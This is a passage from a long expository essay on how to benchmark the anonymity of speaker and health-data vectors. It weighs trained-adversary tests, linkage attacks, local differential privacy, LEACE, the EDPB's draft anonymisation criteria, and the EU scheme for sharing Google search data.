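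Zhao and colleagues argue for this narrower aim. Their example is a shopper who is happy to share past purchases with an advertiser but doesn't want anyone to infer their age. They contrast this aim with differential privacy, which mathematically limits what a release can reveal about whether any one person's data were included. Protecting only the age can leave the purchase data more useful.

They also prove a limit that applies to every attacker, however well trained. If H is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no secret that remains after seeing the vector, any attacker must be wrong at least H / (2 log₂(6/H)) of the time. The limit is cautious: with one bit of uncertainty the formula gives 19%, although the true error would be 50%. It also requires the true value of H. A trained adversary's cross-entropy may be higher than H, so using it instead could overstate the protection. The proof also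 assumes that the attacker knows nothing else that bears on the secret, which supporters of linkage dispute.

The better argument for testing attributes is that a release can be almost impossible to link and still reveal what people most want to hide. Suppose a file on a million people contains one bit for each person, recording whether they have a certain disease. Someone who sees only that bit and wants to name its owner can do no better than guess one name for every "yes" and another for every "no", which will be right for at most two rows. But they learn the diagnosis in every row. Naming one person among a million takes about 19.9 bits, and each row provides at most one. A benchmark that counts correct names would therefore rate the file as almost perfectly safe, while an adversary trained to predict the disease would reveal the leak.

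The recipient of a vector often already knows whose it is, which weakens the argument a supporter of linkage could make that a diagnosis does little harm if nobody knows whose it is. The cloud transcription service that Srivastava and colleagues imagined, for example, would normally know which customer's account each vector came from, so it could infer depression from the vector without re-identifying anyone.

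The classical form of this problem occurs in k-anonymous tables, and Machanavajjhala and others named it the homogeneity attack in 2006. For example, both of the hospital records that could be Peter Lund's list depression. A larger k makes groups with a single shared diagnosis rarer but doesn't rule them out. If three diagnoses are equally common and occur at random, the chance that all five people in a group have the same one is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. If a publisher sorted 100,000 patients into groups of five, about 250 groups would reveal the diagnoses of more than 1,200 people. In real data the number could be much higher, because people of the same age and neighbourhood often have similar illnesses.

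Chen and colleagues describe two later rules, l-diversity and t-closeness, that deal with this by requiring varied values within each group, preferably in the same proportions as in the whole table. The homogeneity attack still relied on outside information, since the attacker needed a register to connect those two records to Lund. But the attack shows that a benchmark should not count only the records that an attacker matches to one person.

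### Putting identity on the list

A trained adversary tests only for the information it was trained to find. Noé, Mohammadamini and colleagues (2020) show how much this can miss in *Adversarial Disentanglement of Speaker Representation for Attribute-Driven Privacy Preservation*. They wanted people to be able to log in to a service by voice without revealing their sex, so they censored sex in x-vectors, a common type of speaker vector. They then measured how often a sex classifier ranked a woman's vector above a man's, where 50% is chance. Censoring reduced this figure from 99% to 55% on test recordings. Speaker verification still worked, though its equal error rate rose from 1.72% to 2.36%.

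This is a success for a voice login but would be a serious failure for the hospital, because vectors that passed the test for sex would still match patients to their interviews almost as well as before. Even the result for sex is provisional, because the classifier had learned from ordinary vectors. Noé and colleagues say that an attacker who trained a new one on the censored vectors might still succeed. The hospital could add depression, age and accent to the list, but it would need labels for each, and it would still miss any attribute nobody had thought of. Publishers of tables had the same trouble when they tried to list every quasi-identifier.

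The obvious reply is to add identity itself to the list of attributes, as Yan and colleagues and Kenne and colleagues did. In theory, this also covers every attribute of a person that never changes, such as birthplace, whether or not anyone listed it. Identity determines these attributes, so a vector can't leak more about them than about identity. A vector that contained nothing about identity would therefore contain nothing about them.

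Klein and Nabi tested censoring on more than 200,000 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, aiming for vectors that would reveal features such as smiles but not names. Without censoring, a post-hoc attacker identified the right celebrity 75% of the time. With censoring, it was right 0.7% of the time, and an attacker with about twice the capacity was right 0.9% of the time. Accuracy on the features fell only from 91% to 90%. Blind guessing would be right about 0.01% of the time, so even the smaller attacker still did about 70 times better than chance.

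The hospital can't remove all the identity information from its file. The file contains one vector per patient, and researchers want the vectors because they contain information about throat disease. Anything a vector reveals about a patient's disease also narrows down who the patient is, just as the useful bit in the one-bit file is also one bit of information about identity. Censoring can at most remove the identity information that the task doesn't need.

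Yan and colleagues' results fit this. They measured how accurately their vectors could be used to judge whether two recordings came from the same speaker, using patients the encoder had never heard. Censoring cut this speaker-matching accuracy from 69% to 55% when the encoder's task was to detect flare-ups, which come and go in the same person, but only from 75% to 73% when the task was to distinguish asthma from COPD, which stays the same for each patient. The second task may have forced the encoder to preserve something permanent about each speaker, but each test had only five patients, so this is far from certain. Yan and colleagues also treat 50% as chance, which is right only if half the pairs come from the same speaker. If the five patients had contributed equally, answering "different" every time would have scored about 80%.

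Klein and Nabi's test was also closed-set, and they leave people outside the training data to future work. An attacker with the hospital's file would face the open-set problem of comparing the patients' vectors with vectors from named recordings. To find out whether censoring has hidden the patients, the hospital would need to make the same comparison, using second recordings of patients whose voices were not used in training. That is already a linkage test, though it uses the hospital's own recordings instead of whatever an outsider might find.

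## The view that only a bound on every attacker will do

Even if both attacks fail on the hospital's vectors, a later attacker may have a better network or better recordings. Attacks are also hard to simulate correctly. *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data* (2024), which examined an advertising feature of Google's Chrome browser, revised its results after a Google engineer pointed out a subtle bug in the simulation. On this view, no number of failed attacks can show that a release is safe, so the publisher needs a proof that limits what any attacker could learn, including attackers nobody has thought of yet.

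### Local differential privacy

The usual way to get such a proof is to add randomness. An ordinary encoder always turns the same recording into the same vector, so anyone who obtains the recording can run the encoder and look for an exact match. Local differential privacy requires a random step before release, and limits how much the result can depend on whose data went in. For any two people's data x and x′, and any set S of possible releases,

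Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) ∈ S]

Here A is the randomised procedure, and ε (epsilon) is a number the publisher chooses, often called the privacy budget. In words, no release can be more than e^ε times as likely to come from one person's data as from another's. At ε = 0 the release doesn't depend on the person at all, which is perfectly private and useless. (A looser version adds a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side. It is zero here.)

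Suppose a clinic asks patients whether they have depression, and each patient's phone flips the answer with probability 1/4 before sending it. A patient with depression then sends "yes" with probability 3/4, three times the probability for a patient without it, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure about any one patient, but with enough answers the clinic can estimate how common depression is.

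The guarantee is attractive because it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, and nothing anyone computes from the release can weaken it. If an attacker thought a vector was equally likely to be Anna Holm's or Ruth Berg's, seeing it could shift those odds to at most e^ε to one.

### The best possible attacker

Carey, Dick and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Re-identification Risk*, worked out what such a limit means for re-identification. Most of them were at Google, which was developing the Chrome feature that they went on to test. They start with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each possible representation. The entry P[i, o] is the probability that person i yields representation o. Here is an invented table for three people:

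| | Representation A | Representation B | Representation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Holm | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Peter Lund | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Omar Said | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Someone picks one of the three at random, draws a representation from that person's row and shows it to an attacker who knows the whole table. The attacker's best strategy is to name whoever has the largest entry in that column, which means Holm for A, Lund for B and Said for C. This is right (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 60% of the time, while blind guessing is right 33% of the time. For n people, the general result is

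best accuracy = (1/n) × Σₒ maxᵢ P[i, o]

No attacker can do better than this, because an attacker gets only one guess per representation and the formula already counts the best one. Finding this limit doesn't require training a network.

The hospital's file does as badly as possible under this formula. Its encoder adds no randomness and every patient has a different vector, so each column in use contains a single 1. The largest entries add up to n, so the best accuracy is 100%. This attacker knows exactly which vector each patient yields, as someone with the clinic's own recordings would. An outsider with an old interview knows much less, and Carey and colleagues also analyse an attacker who has only one other representation of each person. They assume a finite list of possible representations in their proofs, but expect the theory to extend to embeddings.

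The formula gives two limits on the best accuracy. Under k-anonymity, at least k people share each representation, so at most n/k columns are in use. The largest entry in each is 1, so the largest entries add up to at most n/k, and the best accuracy is at most 1/k. Under local differential privacy, the largest entry in a column is at most e^ε times the first person's entry. The first person's entries add up to 1, so the largest entries add up to at most e^ε, and the best accuracy is at most e^ε/n.

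For 10 million people, the second limit gives:

| ε | Highest possible accuracy | People correctly named, at most, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.00003% | 3 |
| 5 | 0.0015% | 148 |
| 10 | 0.22% | 22,026 |
| 16 | 89% | 8.9 million |

The guarantee is excellent at ε = 5 but protects almost no one at ε = 16. The simple formula overstates the risk at high ε because it ignores the other people in each column, whose entries can't be zero. Counting them gives e^ε / (e^ε + n − 1), or 47% at ε = 16, which is still far too high to call the data anonymous.

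The last column of the table depends only on ε, so a small file gets much less protection from the same budget. At ε = 5 the limit is 148 people whether the file covers 10 million or 500, and 148 is 30% of the people in the smaller file.

Carey and colleagues prove these limits for an attacker who sees one representation at a time. An attacker with a whole file can sometimes do better by elimination. Suppose two women, Holm and Berg, each have a 50% chance of yielding a representation unique to her and a 50% chance of yielding one that either could yield. An attacker who sees one representation is right about whose it is 75% of the time. An attacker who sees both is right 87.5% of the time, since recognising either one also identifies the other.

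### Testing Chrome's Topics API

Topics was a Chrome feature for showing people relevant advertisements without revealing their browsing history. Each week the browser worked out a user's five main interests from a list of about 350. When a website requested a topic, the browser usually returned one of the five at random, but 5% of the time it returned a random topic from the whole list. Two websites could still compare the topics they had received over several weeks and guess which of their visitors were the same person.

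Because some of the topics it returns are random, Topics satisfies local differential privacy, but only with a large ε. In a given week, a website had a 19% chance of receiving any particular one of a user's five interests, and a 0.014% chance of receiving any particular topic outside them. The ratio is about 1,331, so ε is about 7.2 for one week. It adds up across weeks, reaching about 58 after eight. For 10 million users, the resulting limit on an attacker's chance of identifying someone passes 100% in the third week, so from then on it provides no guarantee.

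Carey and colleagues therefore had to run attacks to learn anything about longer periods. They simulated Topics on the de-identified browsing histories of 10 million Google users, drew a user at random 10,000 times, and tried to match that user's topics on one website to the right person on another. They used three attacks:

- **Counting mismatches.** The attacker picks the person whose sequence of topics differs in the fewest places.
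- **Weighting by rarity.** A match on an unusual topic counts for more, much as a match on an obscure film did in the Netflix attack. This attack is optimal if some simplifying assumptions hold, for example that a user's topics are independent from week to week.
- **A neural network.** The researchers trained it on 20 million other users to judge whether two sequences belonged to the same person.

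The network was the most accurate, followed closely by the weighted attack, but after eight periods even the network was right less than 3% of the time. Carey and colleagues also tried the mismatch attack on the listening records of about a million people. Using four random songs per person in each of two databases, it matched about 1% of the people.

A success rate of less than 3% can still be far better than blind guessing, which would be right once in 10 million tries. A rate near 3% would be about 300,000 times better and would mean correctly matching about 300,000 of the 10 million users.

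The result from the three attacks also isn't a limit on what other attackers could do. Carey and colleagues say that future researchers may find stronger attacks, and they left out any other information that websites have about their visitors. But they also assumed that everyone visited both sites in every period, which made matching easier. They had only four weeks of data, so their eight seven-day periods overlapped. The framework can give an upper limit on any attacker's success, but in its main application the useful number came from three particular attacks, and this view considers that kind of evidence insufficient.

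Google then decided to retire Topics, for reasons that had little to do with privacy. Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, announced the retirement of Topics and several related features, citing low adoption. Chrome had decided to keep third-party cookies, which by design let advertising companies follow a browser from site to site. In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (2025), a discussion thread for Chrome's developers, Xiao reported that the share of page loads using Topics fell from about 13% in November 2025 to 4.9% in June 2026, and proposed replacing the code with a stub in Chrome 152. Google's *Chrome 152* (2026), the notes for that August release, lists the removal of a related feature but doesn't mention Topics.

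### A proof against linear models only

A publisher could settle for a proof that covers only one class of attacker. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, offer one for linear models, such as logistic regression. They prove that no linear model can do better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. This holds for any convex loss, a family of error measures that includes cross-entropy. For example, if patients with and without depression have the same average vector, logistic regression will predict who is depressed no better than giving every patient the same probability.

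Their method makes the smallest change to the vectors that achieves this. It rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions in which the group averages differ, and then undoes the rescaling. They tested it on short biographies that BERT, a language model, had turned into vectors. Afterwards, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while its accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The method doesn't require training an adversary, and the result holds for every linear model, not just the one tested.

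But the previous section's example, in which multiplying two numbers reveals who has depression, already meets the condition because patients with and without depression both average (0, 0). LEACE would change nothing, and the product would still reveal every diagnosis. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore includes nonlinear attackers when evaluating such methods.

Even a simple rule can get around the guarantee. Suppose the hospital releases one number per patient, which is 0 for everyone without depression, −1 for 90% of those with it and 9 for the other 10%. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression can't use the number to predict depression. But anyone who labels the negative numbers "depressed" will catch 90% of the cases with no false alarms.

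The method also works badly when the secret is identity. The hospital's file has one vector per patient, so each patient's average is that vector, and making the averages equal would make all the vectors identical. Several recordings of each patient may not help, because a 192-number vector has only 192 directions to remove and the averages of 193 patients can differ in all of them. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) works through a case in which the information to be erased involves every dimension and LEACE turns every vector into zeros.

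Belrose and colleagues conjecture that stopping nonlinear attackers with a similar edit is intractable without destroying the useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They point out that in the worst case a vector could contain the secret in encrypted form.

### The cost in usefulness

The main objection to demanding a proof is that vectors with a small ε may be useless. Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, tested this by computing a speaker vector of 2,048 numbers from a recording, randomising it, and generating new speech from the randomised vector and the original words. When they randomised it by adding noise, they needed "prohibitively large privacy budgets" to hide the speaker.

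The formula for their noise shows why it is so hard to prove a guarantee while keeping the vectors useful. The noise has an average length of d × Δ/ε, where d is the number of dimensions and Δ is the largest possible distance between two speakers' vectors. At ε = 5, the noise in a 2,048-dimensional vector would be about 410 times as long as Δ on average. Reducing that average to Δ would require ε = 2,048, but for 10 million people the guarantee is already close to worthless at ε = 16.

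The second method did much better. It replaces the speaker's vector with one from a public pool of donors, chosen at random but with a preference for similar voices. A donor with cosine similarity s to the speaker gets a weight of e^(εs/4). At ε = 5, a donor with a similarity of 0.99 is only about twice as likely to be picked as one with 0.41. At small values of ε, the method brought the attacker's equal error rate to chance level.

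That answers the objection well if people only need the words, as in the cloud transcription service. It doesn't help the hospital much, because the hospital's researchers want to study throat disease and would receive the voices of unrelated donors. The guarantee also covers only the voice. Tsaprazlis and colleagues leave the words unchanged, and they note that a person's vocabulary and phrasing depend on who that person is.

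A compromise is to let the limit grow with the distance between two people's vectors, so that the procedure only has to hide each speaker among similar speakers. Tsaprazlis and colleagues reject this because people with distinctive voices, who are the easiest to link, would get the weakest protection.

Other systems add noise but get no formal guarantee for their output. Tura-Vecino, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Semantic Disentangled Privacy-preserving Speech Representation Learning*, describe an Amazon system that turns speech into tokens meant to hide the speaker. They acknowledge that gradient reversal guarantees nothing for speakers outside the training data, so they add differentially private noise, but only during training. In use, a recording always produces the same tokens, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The system may still hide speakers well, but only testing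 can establish whether it does.

*Mixed-Precision Information Bottlenecks for On-Device Trait-State Disentanglement in Bipolar Agitation Detection* (2026) makes a more careful claim. The researchers added noise to stored voice vectors, which cut an attacker's score to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, and worsened performance on the useful task by only 0.029 on that task's own measure. They declined to state an ε because they couldn't tightly bound how far the network's output might move from one person to another. A publisher can solve that problem by capping the length of every vector, as Tura-Vecino and colleagues do in training, but would then have to add enough noise to cover the largest distance still possible between two vectors.

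Supporters of this view can accept all of this and reply that the trade-off between privacy and usefulness exists whether or not anyone measures it. If a vector is useful because it describes one person in detail, nobody should expect it to be anonymous. Noise does much less harm to statistics about large groups, where it mostly averages out, as in the depression survey.

### Outside knowledge and other harms

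The limits of 1/k and e^ε/n also depend on the attacker knowing nothing about the people beyond what is in the table, which Carey and colleagues call a closed-world assumption. Linkage attacks succeed because attackers do know other things. Five patients might share a representation, but an attacker who knows that four of them were abroad on the day of the recording can tell that it belongs to the fifth, so the limit of one in five no longer holds.

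Carey and colleagues reply that the assumption is reasonable in some settings, such as when a company strictly controls what its employees can see and wants to know whether one of them could re-identify users. Their attack results don't depend on the assumption, since extra information can only raise the risk.

Local differential privacy copes better than k-anonymity with what an attacker already knows, because its limit on how much the odds can change holds regardless. But an attacker who knows more starts from better odds. If other clues have narrowed a voice down to 10 equally likely patients, then under the tighter formula the attacker can pick the right one up to 94% of the time at ε = 5, and up to 23% at ε = 1. A budget that looks safe for 10 million strangers may therefore give very little protection to someone the attacker has almost identified.

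Carey and colleagues also say that re-identification is "only one of the many privacy and safety requirements" of real systems, and that many of these systems will need differential privacy too. The file with one disease bit per person, for example, has a negligible re-identification risk but does not satisfy local differential privacy for any ε.

Differential privacy limits attribute inference, but this requires a much smaller ε than limiting re-identification does. Suppose 5% of patients have depression. At ε = 5, which limited correct names to 148 in 10 million, a single release could still raise an attacker's estimate for one patient from 5% to 89%. At ε = 1, it could raise the estimate only to 12.5%. But at ε = 1, Tsaprazlis and colleagues' formula would add noise to a vector of 192 numbers with an average length 192 times the largest distance between any two patients' vectors.

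## The view that the test depends on who holds the data

The bounds in the previous section hold for every attacker, so they are the same for a university that keeps the hospital's file on a locked server and an advertising company that owns millions of recordings. Under European data protection law, however, the same file can be anonymous when one organisation holds it and personal data when another does. Regulators and many privacy consultants conclude that no single attack can be the benchmark, because the test should depend on which attacks a particular holder could realistically carry out.

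The answer matters because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over supposedly anonymised data that was not anonymous.

### The court case behind the view

The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes that only it could connect to the names, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their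 comments.

The court held that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to find out who the people are. But the SRB had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them. Likewise, the hospital would have to tell its patients who receives their vectors, because it knows whose they are, even if the vectors were anonymous for an outside institute.

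### Means reasonably likely to be used

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, built on this ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July and open to comments until 30 October. The draft defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require a name. In one example, an advertising company recognises people across websites by their browser settings and chooses which adverts to show them. By the same reasoning, a call centre that recognises a returning caller from a voice vector has identified that caller, even if it never learns who they are.

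A person is identifiable if someone could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". Data is anonymous if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in practice, even if it isn't zero. The likelihood may be insignificant because identification is impossible, because it would take disproportionate time, money and labour, or because the law forbids it. According to the EDPB, the likelihood depends on how detailed and unusual the records are, who can access them, what other information exists, what that information would cost to obtain, and what technology can do now or foreseeably will.

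The test also counts means that the holder could get from someone else. In another example, a company's business partner lacks the skill to re-identify the people in a file but could easily hire a firm that has it, so the firm's technique counts. If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify the people, the data become personal for the recipient as well.

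The EDPB is wary of three common assurances:

- **"Nobody would want to."** It cautions against relying on an attacker's lack of motive, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and identification can happen by accident. The value of the information still matters if it would make the effort worthwhile.
- **"It would be illegal."** A holder can generally assume that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't, such as weak enforcement or earlier breaches.
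- **"The contract forbids it."** A contract doesn't count as a legal prohibition. It can add to technical protection but can't replace it, since the parties may revise or ignore it.

A file is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. Otherwise the holder must treat the whole file as personal data, unless it handles the risky records separately. This standard is harder to meet for larger files. Suppose each patient independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a voice so distinctive that an attacker could match it with confidence. The chance that a file of 1,000 patients contains no such voice is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

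Anonymous data can also become personal again, once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant. The EDPB advises holders to reassess their data periodically because attacks improve and more outside information appears, and it expects AI agents to make both easier to use. This advice is much more useful to a hospital that can cut off access to a server than to one that has posted its file online, where copies will remain whatever the new assessment finds.

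### Three criteria and two ways to apply them

The draft proposes three criteria to make the assessment manageable. If a file meets all three, its holder can safely treat it as anonymous.

**No Record Isolation** means that no combination of values in the file is unique to one person. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* gives the example of a table of five patients, which fails because each combination of sex, birth date, postcode and diagnosis occurs only once. The holder can usually check this from the file alone.

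**No Linkage** means that nobody can match a record to one in another dataset about the same person, with certainty or with what Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) calls "high likelihood". According to PPC Land, the draft's example is a board game shop that checks its sales records against a public website where people list the games they own. Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on Netflix worked the same way, and the EDPB cites it as a reason not to assume that errors in the data will prevent a match.

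**No Inference** means nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion from the file. A conclusion is specific if it is about one identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the file rather than on general knowledge. For example, someone who knows that green is a popular colour can guess that Connor likes green, but the guess doesn't come from any data about Connor.

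When it is unclear where a conclusion came from, the EDPB suggests producing the file a second time without the person's data. If someone can draw the same conclusion about John Smith from both versions, it comes from what is true of people like Smith. If they can draw it only from the version that includes Smith's data, the file reveals something about him. Differential privacy is based on a similar comparison, but it sets a mathematical limit on the difference for every possible conclusion, while the EDPB's test checks one conclusion at a time.

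When data fails a criterion, the holder has to check whether the failure would let someone single out a person. If a record links to another dataset, for instance, the holder tests the combined information against the same criteria and may find that it is still anonymous.

A holder can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the simplified approach, the holder ignores differences between recipients and considers whether anyone with the right information could identify people. This is easier, and when it gives the wrong answer, it usually treats anonymous data as personal. Under the contextual approach, the holder considers what each relevant party could realistically do. This follows the legal standard more closely, but a holder who overlooks someone's abilities may wrongly declare the data anonymous, so the EDPB recommends a safety margin. The EDPB also suggests starting with the simplified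 approach and turning to the contextual one if the holder finds a possible attack.

### The hospital's vectors in two pairs of hands

Applying the criteria to vectors takes some interpretation, because the draft's passages on AI are about trained models. For example, they include a warning that someone might extract personal data from a model by prompting it with facts about a person. But the draft's definition of a record is broad enough to include a vector, because it covers all the values that relate to one person, including images.

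Suppose the hospital produces its vectors with a secret encoder that it trained itself, then sends the file of vectors and throat diagnoses to an independent research institute. The file fails No Record Isolation, since every patient's vector is different. We learn very little from this, because almost any list of 192 finely measured numbers would be unique, even if the hospital had removed everything about the speaker.

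No Linkage is more informative. The EDPB says data are likely to meet it if nobody has recorded the same information elsewhere, and mentions bodily states that vary over time as an example. Speaker vectors are close to the opposite, because people leave recordings of their voices in many places and the encoder is built to give the same person similar vectors each time. The file therefore fails under the simplified approach, but it may pass under the contextual approach because the institute can't turn a patient's podcast into a comparable vector without the encoder. The institute would still have to check that no diagnosis is rare enough to match a news story.

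The institute could train a model on other data to predict depression from the vectors, and might learn that the patient in row 12 is probably depressed. For the EDPB, this doesn't violate No Inference as long as nobody can identify that patient, because the conclusion isn't specific. But people who would use a trained adversary as the benchmark would count the prediction as a leak whether or not anyone could tell whose row it was.

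The file could therefore be anonymous for the institute, but only under strict conditions. The institute must be free to decide how it uses the data, because an organisation that only follows the hospital's instructions has to judge the file from the hospital's perspective. It must also have no realistic way to get the encoder or a good substitute. The institute would fail this second condition if the hospital had used one of the many speaker encoders that anyone can download.

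Next suppose the recipient is a company that has the encoder and recordings of named customers. It can run the recordings through the encoder and compare the results with the hospital's vectors. If one customer clearly matches row 12, the company learns that customer's throat diagnosis, and the file fails all three criteria. The extra analysis doesn't change this, because the match leads directly to a name.

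The match has to be reliable enough to act on. In one of the draft's examples, an attacker's salary estimates are right for one employee, but the attacker can't tell which one, so the EDPB doesn't count the attack as a success. A search that returns one correct match among 110 false ones would fail for the same reason. But an attack that confidently identifies only one person counts, and one such patient is enough to make the hospital's whole file personal data unless the hospital separates the records.

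The vectors would become personal data for the institute too if the institute, or someone who stole the file from it, were reasonably likely to pass the file to the company. In a similar EDPB example, an institute holds a table of patients' sex, birth year, shortened postcode and diagnosis. The institute accepts that staff, hackers, public authorities or an accidental recipient might see the table. But it considers it extremely unlikely that any of them would know that a particular person was a patient in the study, which they would need to know to link that person to a record.

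That reasoning works for facts known mainly to friends and family, but it is harder to apply to genetic data. Chatzitheodorou points out in *It's all 'relative'* that an attacker might use relatives' genetic information to identify a patient, even if the relatives never receive the file. Voices present a similar problem, because a patient's friends may never see the vectors, but a thief could identify the patient using an interview the friends posted online.

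An important part of the assessment in all these cases is whether a given recipient could carry out linkage. A hospital that wants to publish its file for anyone to download would have to consider whether anyone at all could do so, and the contextual approach would therefore give nearly the same answer as the linkage benchmark.

### The British and American versions

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office comes closer to a single benchmark with its motivated-intruder test, introduced in a 2012 code of practice. The tester imagines someone who has no prior knowledge but wants to identify a person in the data. This intruder is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more. The basic test doesn't assume hacking skills, specialist equipment or a willingness to commit crimes such as burglary.

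Because the intruder is motivated by definition, a publisher can't pass the test by arguing that nobody would bother. The harder question for vectors is what counts as specialist knowledge. Comparing voices with a neural network would have been beyond most intruders in 2012. Now a person can download an encoder and ask an AI agent to write the code, so the test has become stricter even though its wording hasn't changed.

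Under US health privacy rules, hospitals can de-identify patient data in two ways. The first is to delete 18 kinds of identifier, including "voice prints". Vectors from an encoder trained to recognise speakers arguably count as voice prints, so the hospital would probably need the second way, expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify a patient, using the file alone or with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. The rules don't define "very small", so two competent experts could disagree about the same file.

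### Google's search records

In 2026, EU regulators had to apply this view to search data, which are highly revealing and hard to blur. The Digital Markets Act requires Google to share these data with rival search engines after anonymising the people who made the searches. The rivals most need data on rare searches, which also carry the highest risk of identifying someone. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings sharing Google search data* states that Google's first version of the dataset removed 90 to 100% of unique queries and that rivals showed no meaningful interest in it.

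The Commission therefore designed its own scheme and adopted it in July. A privacy consultant whom it paid for advice, Ted, in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, explains the main technical steps:

1. Google deletes user identifiers and precise timestamps, which breaks each person's search history into separate queries.
2. It removes any query containing a word, name or address that fewer than 50 people searched for in the past year.
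3. It removes the longest 5% of queries in each language.
4. It replaces locations with large regions and devices with three broad types. At least 1,000 signed-in users must share each combination of region, device type and language.
5. It reconnects up to three queries if, for example, a user simply added words to the previous one.

The deleted timestamps show why linkage matters. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission hits the nail on the head* notes that the times of a person's searches form a behavioural signature, which an attacker could match to any other timed log of that person's activity.

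These steps leave some risk, which contracts are supposed to deal with. Recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment, delete them after 13 months and never try to link them to other data. An independent auditor checks recipients before they get access and every year afterwards. Ted says the technical steps are sufficient if an attacker has no significant chance of finding a chosen person's searches or naming the person behind a random search, and can't identify large numbers of people by fairly simple methods. A few identifiable records are acceptable under this standard. Ted considers a guarantee against every attacker largely incompatible with useful search data, and the scheme deliberately doesn't offer one.

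The data protection authorities accepted this combination in principle. Talus (2026), who chairs their board, wrote to the Commission that technical measures must play the prominent role, but that contracts can reduce the remaining risk when EU law requires the company to impose them. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Talus called the click data "highly unique" in the same letter and suggested adding noise. Published accounts of the final decision don't mention any noise.

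Peter Craddock, a Brussels lawyer, argues that the authorities held the Commission to a looser standard than they set for everyone else two months later. *Anonymisation, Two Ways* describes the conflict more precisely. The July draft treats an attack as successful if it identifies one person, and it requires protection for everyone in the file, so a low average risk isn't enough. If people can still be identified from the data after the technical steps, a promise not to identify them doesn't make the data anonymous.

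Google attacked the scheme on similar grounds. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* reports the company's claim that its testers could reverse the anonymisation in two hours. Ted replies that the testers used an earlier version, ignored the contractual protections, used more resources than a real recipient would, and mostly didn't confirm their matches. But the Commission did respond to some of the findings by enlarging the regions, raising the minimum group size and removing sponsored results. Google has since appealed, according to *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026).

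The scheme's defenders have a point when they say that a unique record needn't reveal whose it is, as the title of Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* has it. The July draft makes much the same point about No Record Isolation. The scheme and the draft seem to differ on the harder issue of whether a small number of people may remain identifiable.

The hospital can't simply copy the arrangement. Talus stresses that it might not be enough in other circumstances, and the hospital's contract with an institute would normally be an ordinary agreement rather than one imposed by EU law. The hospital's data are also harder to break up, because a speaker vector is already a summary of one person, whereas Google can separate a person's searches so that nobody can combine them.

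### How often do real attacks succeed?

People who assess health data for a living often add a factor that the other views leave out. Khaled El Emam, a Canadian researcher who has written widely used guidance on the subject, multiplies the chance that someone will attempt re-identification by the chance that the attempt will succeed:

risk = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

If strict controls reduce the chance of an attempt to 10%, and 20% of attempts would succeed, the risk is 2%. Publishing the same file openly might make an attempt almost certain, and the risk would then be close to 20%. The formula explains why the same data can be acceptable in one place and not in another. But the result depends on an estimate of what people will try to do, which depends partly on their motives, and the EDPB warns against relying on motive.

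The evidence most often cited for low risk is *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (2011), by El Emam, Jonker and colleagues. They found 14 published attacks, which re-identified 26% of records on average. For health data the average was 34%, but with so few studies the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 74%. Only two of the 14 attacks targeted data that the publisher had de-identified according to existing standards. The one on health data, which Barth-Jones cites and Sweeney criticises, correctly matched two of about 15,000 patients.

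This suggests that most of the famous attacks succeeded because publishers had de-identified the data poorly, and that competent de-identification makes a large difference. But for health data, this conclusion rests on that one disputed study. Later reviews, including Powar and Beresford's, are larger. Henriksen-Bulmer and Jeary's *Re-identification attacks* (2016) covered 55 papers and found that 73% of successful attacks had taken place since 2009. These longer lists of attacks show that researchers have found more ways to attack data, but they don't measure how often an attack on a well-protected file succeeds.

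Critics reply that published attacks are a poor guide to real ones. A data broker who matches patients to customers has good reason to keep quiet, and the patients can't tell it has happened. Researchers who do publish often stop once they have proved their point, as Narayanan and Shmatikov did after two convincing matches. There is also a bias in the other direction, because failed attacks are harder to publish than successful ones. The literature may therefore overstate the success rate of attacks and understate the number that succeed, and nobody knows by how much.

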